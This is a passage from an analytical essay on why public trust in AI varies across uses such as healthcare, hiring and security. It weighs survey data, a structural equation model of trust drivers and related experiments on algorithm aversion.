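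Security AI also doesn't quite fit the explanation. Police and state agencies use it, and government drew the least confidence in both groups of countries, yet security AI ranked second in 2022. This is only mild evidence against the explanation, because people may trust the police more than the government, and the confidence figures come from a later survey.

The larger problem is that the confidence question already mentions AI. Someone who distrusts medical AI has good reason to doubt that hospitals will use it well, whatever they think of doctors. To test whether trust in doctors carries over to AI, researchers would need to ask about doctors without mentioning AI, or change who uses the system and keep everything else the same.

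*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may trust a passage more when its subject is medicine. In its experiment, participants rated passages of advice about medicine and wellness, finance, and AI-generated information. They did not assess an AI system used by a doctor. Average trust was 4.15 for the medical passages, 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI-generated information. The medical passages led by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the gap between healthcare AI and HR AI in the 2022 survey. But participants also gave the medical passages the highest ratings for perceived likelihood, so those passages may have been easier to believe. Because the experiment did not include hiring, it can't explain why HR AI comes last.

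### The habit of giving health information

People share information more readily with healthcare AI than with other kinds, which Gillespie's team attributes to patients' habit of confiding in doctors. Of the three explanations, this one best matches where the gap is.

This explanation is weak because people also routinely give information to employers. Applicants send their work history, qualifications and the names of referees, and employees supply bank details and sick notes. The explanation fits recommender AI even less well, since it ranked last for information sharing even though users of social media and online shops provide data about themselves every day.

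Part of the answer may be that people don't notice this kind of sharing. In the 2024 survey, 90% of respondents used social media, but 47% didn't know that it relies on AI. A patient, by contrast, usually chooses to describe a symptom in order to get treatment, and expects the doctor to keep it private. Those conditions may matter more than the habit of sharing data, but the survey did not measure them separately. Some respondents who said they would share data with healthcare AI may also have been thinking of sharing it with their doctor.

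### The statistical model of trust

Gillespie's team also built a statistical model of why some people trust AI more than others. They used structural equation modelling, which combines related survey questions into broader measures and estimates several relationships at once. The model has four "drivers": perceived benefits, perceived risks, knowledge of AI, and an institutional driver, which combines the belief that laws and safeguards are adequate with confidence in the bodies that develop and use AI.

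| Driver | 2022 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional safeguards and confidence | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Perceived benefits | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Perceived risks | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Knowledge | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Variation in trust explained | 84% | 79% |

The figures for the drivers are standardised coefficients. Each gives the expected difference in trust, in standard deviations, between two people who differ by one standard deviation on that driver but are equal on the other three. In 2022, for example, a person one standard deviation higher than another in perceived benefits would on average be 0.37 standard deviations higher in trust. Standardising the figures lets readers compare drivers that the survey measured on different scales.

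On these figures, benefits and confidence in institutions look like good candidates for explaining the gap between uses. A gap of 0.4 points on the trust scale is about 0.27 standard deviations, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose the 2022 coefficients described causes, and healthcare AI scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than HR AI on both benefits and institutional confidence. The expected difference in trust would be

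0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.50 ≈ 0.26

which is nearly the whole gap. If benefits did all the work, the two uses would have to differ by about 0.7 standard deviations in perceived benefits, which is a lot. The explanations are therefore arithmetically possible, especially in combination, but the 0.3 is an assumption, and the rest of the calculation depends on reading the coefficients as causes.

The data are correlations from a single questionnaire, so they don't show that believing in the safeguards or benefits causes people to trust AI. A person who trusts AI for some other reason, perhaps because they enjoy using it, may assume that the safeguards are adequate and the benefits large. The 2024 answers make this quite likely. 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet 43% agreed that current regulation and safeguards were sufficient. Many of those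 who agreed can't have based that view on the rules themselves.

Some of the questions also overlap. One item in the 2024 measure of safeguards is about whether there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with the use of the AI. Feeling comfortable with an AI system is close to trusting it, so a strong relationship between the two answers partly reflects the wording. The outcome also includes perceived trustworthiness, which makes it broader than willingness to trust.

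The drivers are hard to separate from one another too. For standardised coefficients β and correlations r between drivers i and j, the share of variation explained is

R² = Σ βᵢ² + 2 Σ βᵢβⱼrᵢⱼ (the second sum counts each pair once)

The squared 2022 coefficients add up to 0.42, which is half of the 84%. The other half must come from the second sum, which is large only if the drivers correlate strongly. People who see large benefits in AI evidently also tend to be confident about institutions, so it is hard to tell from the model which of the two matters more. Between the surveys, the coefficient for benefits fell from 0.37 to 0.23 while the coefficient for institutions rose. The change could be real, or it could come from the different countries and uses in the second survey.

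Most importantly for the ranking, the model pools all the uses and explains differences between people rather than between uses. Use case accounts for only about 1% of the variation in trust, and the 2022 model leaves 16% unexplained, so it could fit just as well even if its drivers explained none of the gap between healthcare AI and HR AI. The researchers could test this by adding the use case to the model and checking how much of the gap remains after accounting for people's views on benefits and institutions. Even then, they would have only correlations between those views and trust.

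### Experiments on the task and the decision-maker

Experiments can test explanations more conclusively because they change one feature at a time. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018), participants read about decisions at work that either a manager or an algorithm made. They judged the algorithm about as fair and trustworthy as the manager for assigning and scheduling work, but less so for hiring and evaluating staff, where it also provoked more negative feelings. Participants thought an algorithm lacked the intuition and judgement to assess a person, and they found evaluation by a machine dehumanising.

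Benefits and trust in institutions do not fully explain this result. An employer gains from both good scheduling and good hiring, and it is equally trustworthy in both cases, so something about judging people must matter as well. In the 2022 survey, people were also more comfortable with AI that helps with tasks at work than with AI in recruitment. However, Lee's algorithm made the decision itself, whereas the HR AI in the surveys informs a manager.

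When it comes to automated hiring, the public may worry more about losing human contact than about unfairness, the most familiar concern. In the 2024 survey, 83% of people were concerned about losing human interaction and connection, compared with 68% about bias or unfair treatment. In every country, either bias or environmental impact ranked last among the listed risks. These figures combine all the uses, and people asked about HR AI may have worried more about bias than other respondents did. Still, what Lee's participants objected to was closer to the loss of human contact than to biased data.

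Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, proposed a more general explanation, that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. They tested it in four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. Presenting the same task as more objective also raised trust in the algorithm. Reading a scan probably seems more objective than judging a job applicant, which would put healthcare above HR. The explanation fits reliance less well. If people prefer AI for objective tasks, they should be especially willing to rely on it for diagnosis, but in 2022 healthcare ranked fourth of five on willingness to rely on AI.

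*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) helps explain that low figure. The researchers offered students a free stress assessment, and 40% signed up when a person would make it, compared with about 27% when a computer would. Later experiments traced the reluctance to a fear that AI would overlook what was unique about the patient. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

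Job applicants could worry about being treated as just another case at least as much as patients do. The surveys' description of healthcare AI sounds personal because it mentions details of the individual patient, while their description of HR AI sounds more like sorting people into types. If that difference affects trust, an employer could narrow the gap with healthcare by showing applicants that the system considers their particular circumstances. No one has tested this on the surveys' own descriptions.

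The finding about other patients may also help explain why people were more willing to rely on security AI than on any other kind in 2022, since most of them would expect it to judge somebody else. They were least willing to rely on healthcare AI and HR AI, which could make a serious mistake about them. This explanation fits the five uses quite well, but it is speculative because security differs from the others in many ways. It also conflicts somewhat with the distinction Biały and colleagues draw between care and control. They report that people see AI differently in healthcare and education than in policing and defence, and HR AI has elements of control, such as predicting who will quit. If control alone put people off, security AI would have ranked much lower.

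Whether a human makes the decision clearly matters to people in medicine, and recent work suggests it still does. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), survey respondents said that AI lacks empathy and accountability, and that they trusted human professionals more, particularly in healthcare. Some preferred to combine the two, such as by checking one source against the other. These comments show some people's reasons but not how common they are. They also fit the 2019 experiments, since people can welcome AI that helps a doctor even if they object to AI that replaces one.

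The surveys describe a human making the decision in both cases, a doctor in healthcare and a manager in HR, so having a human decide can't by itself explain why respondents trust AI more in healthcare. It could contribute if respondents expect doctors to question the AI's output and managers to accept it. An experiment could test this by telling people how often the human overrules the system.

The same study found that respondents tended to trust either AI or humans, regardless of the content or source of the information. This is consistent with the Gillespie surveys, in which trust depended only slightly on the use case.

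### The same demands for every use

People asked for much the same things whichever use they had read about. In the 2022 survey they endorsed the same principles for all the uses, among them data privacy, accuracy and human oversight. The 2024 survey asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system, and Gillespie and colleagues report these shares:

| Assurance | More willing to trust |
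|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| A human can correct, override or challenge the output | 84% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party vouches for the system | 74% |

In the 17 countries covered by both surveys, the share of people who said they would be more willing to trust AI if such measures were in place as assurances rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024. Agreeing to a list of safeguards in a survey is easy, so these figures probably overstate how much the measures would change people's minds.

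Demands that are the same for every use can't explain why people trust some uses more than others. Trust could instead depend on whether people expect the organization using the AI, such as a hospital or an employer, to meet those demands. HR AI's low trustworthiness scores in the 2022 survey are consistent with this explanation, though respondents rated the system, not employers.
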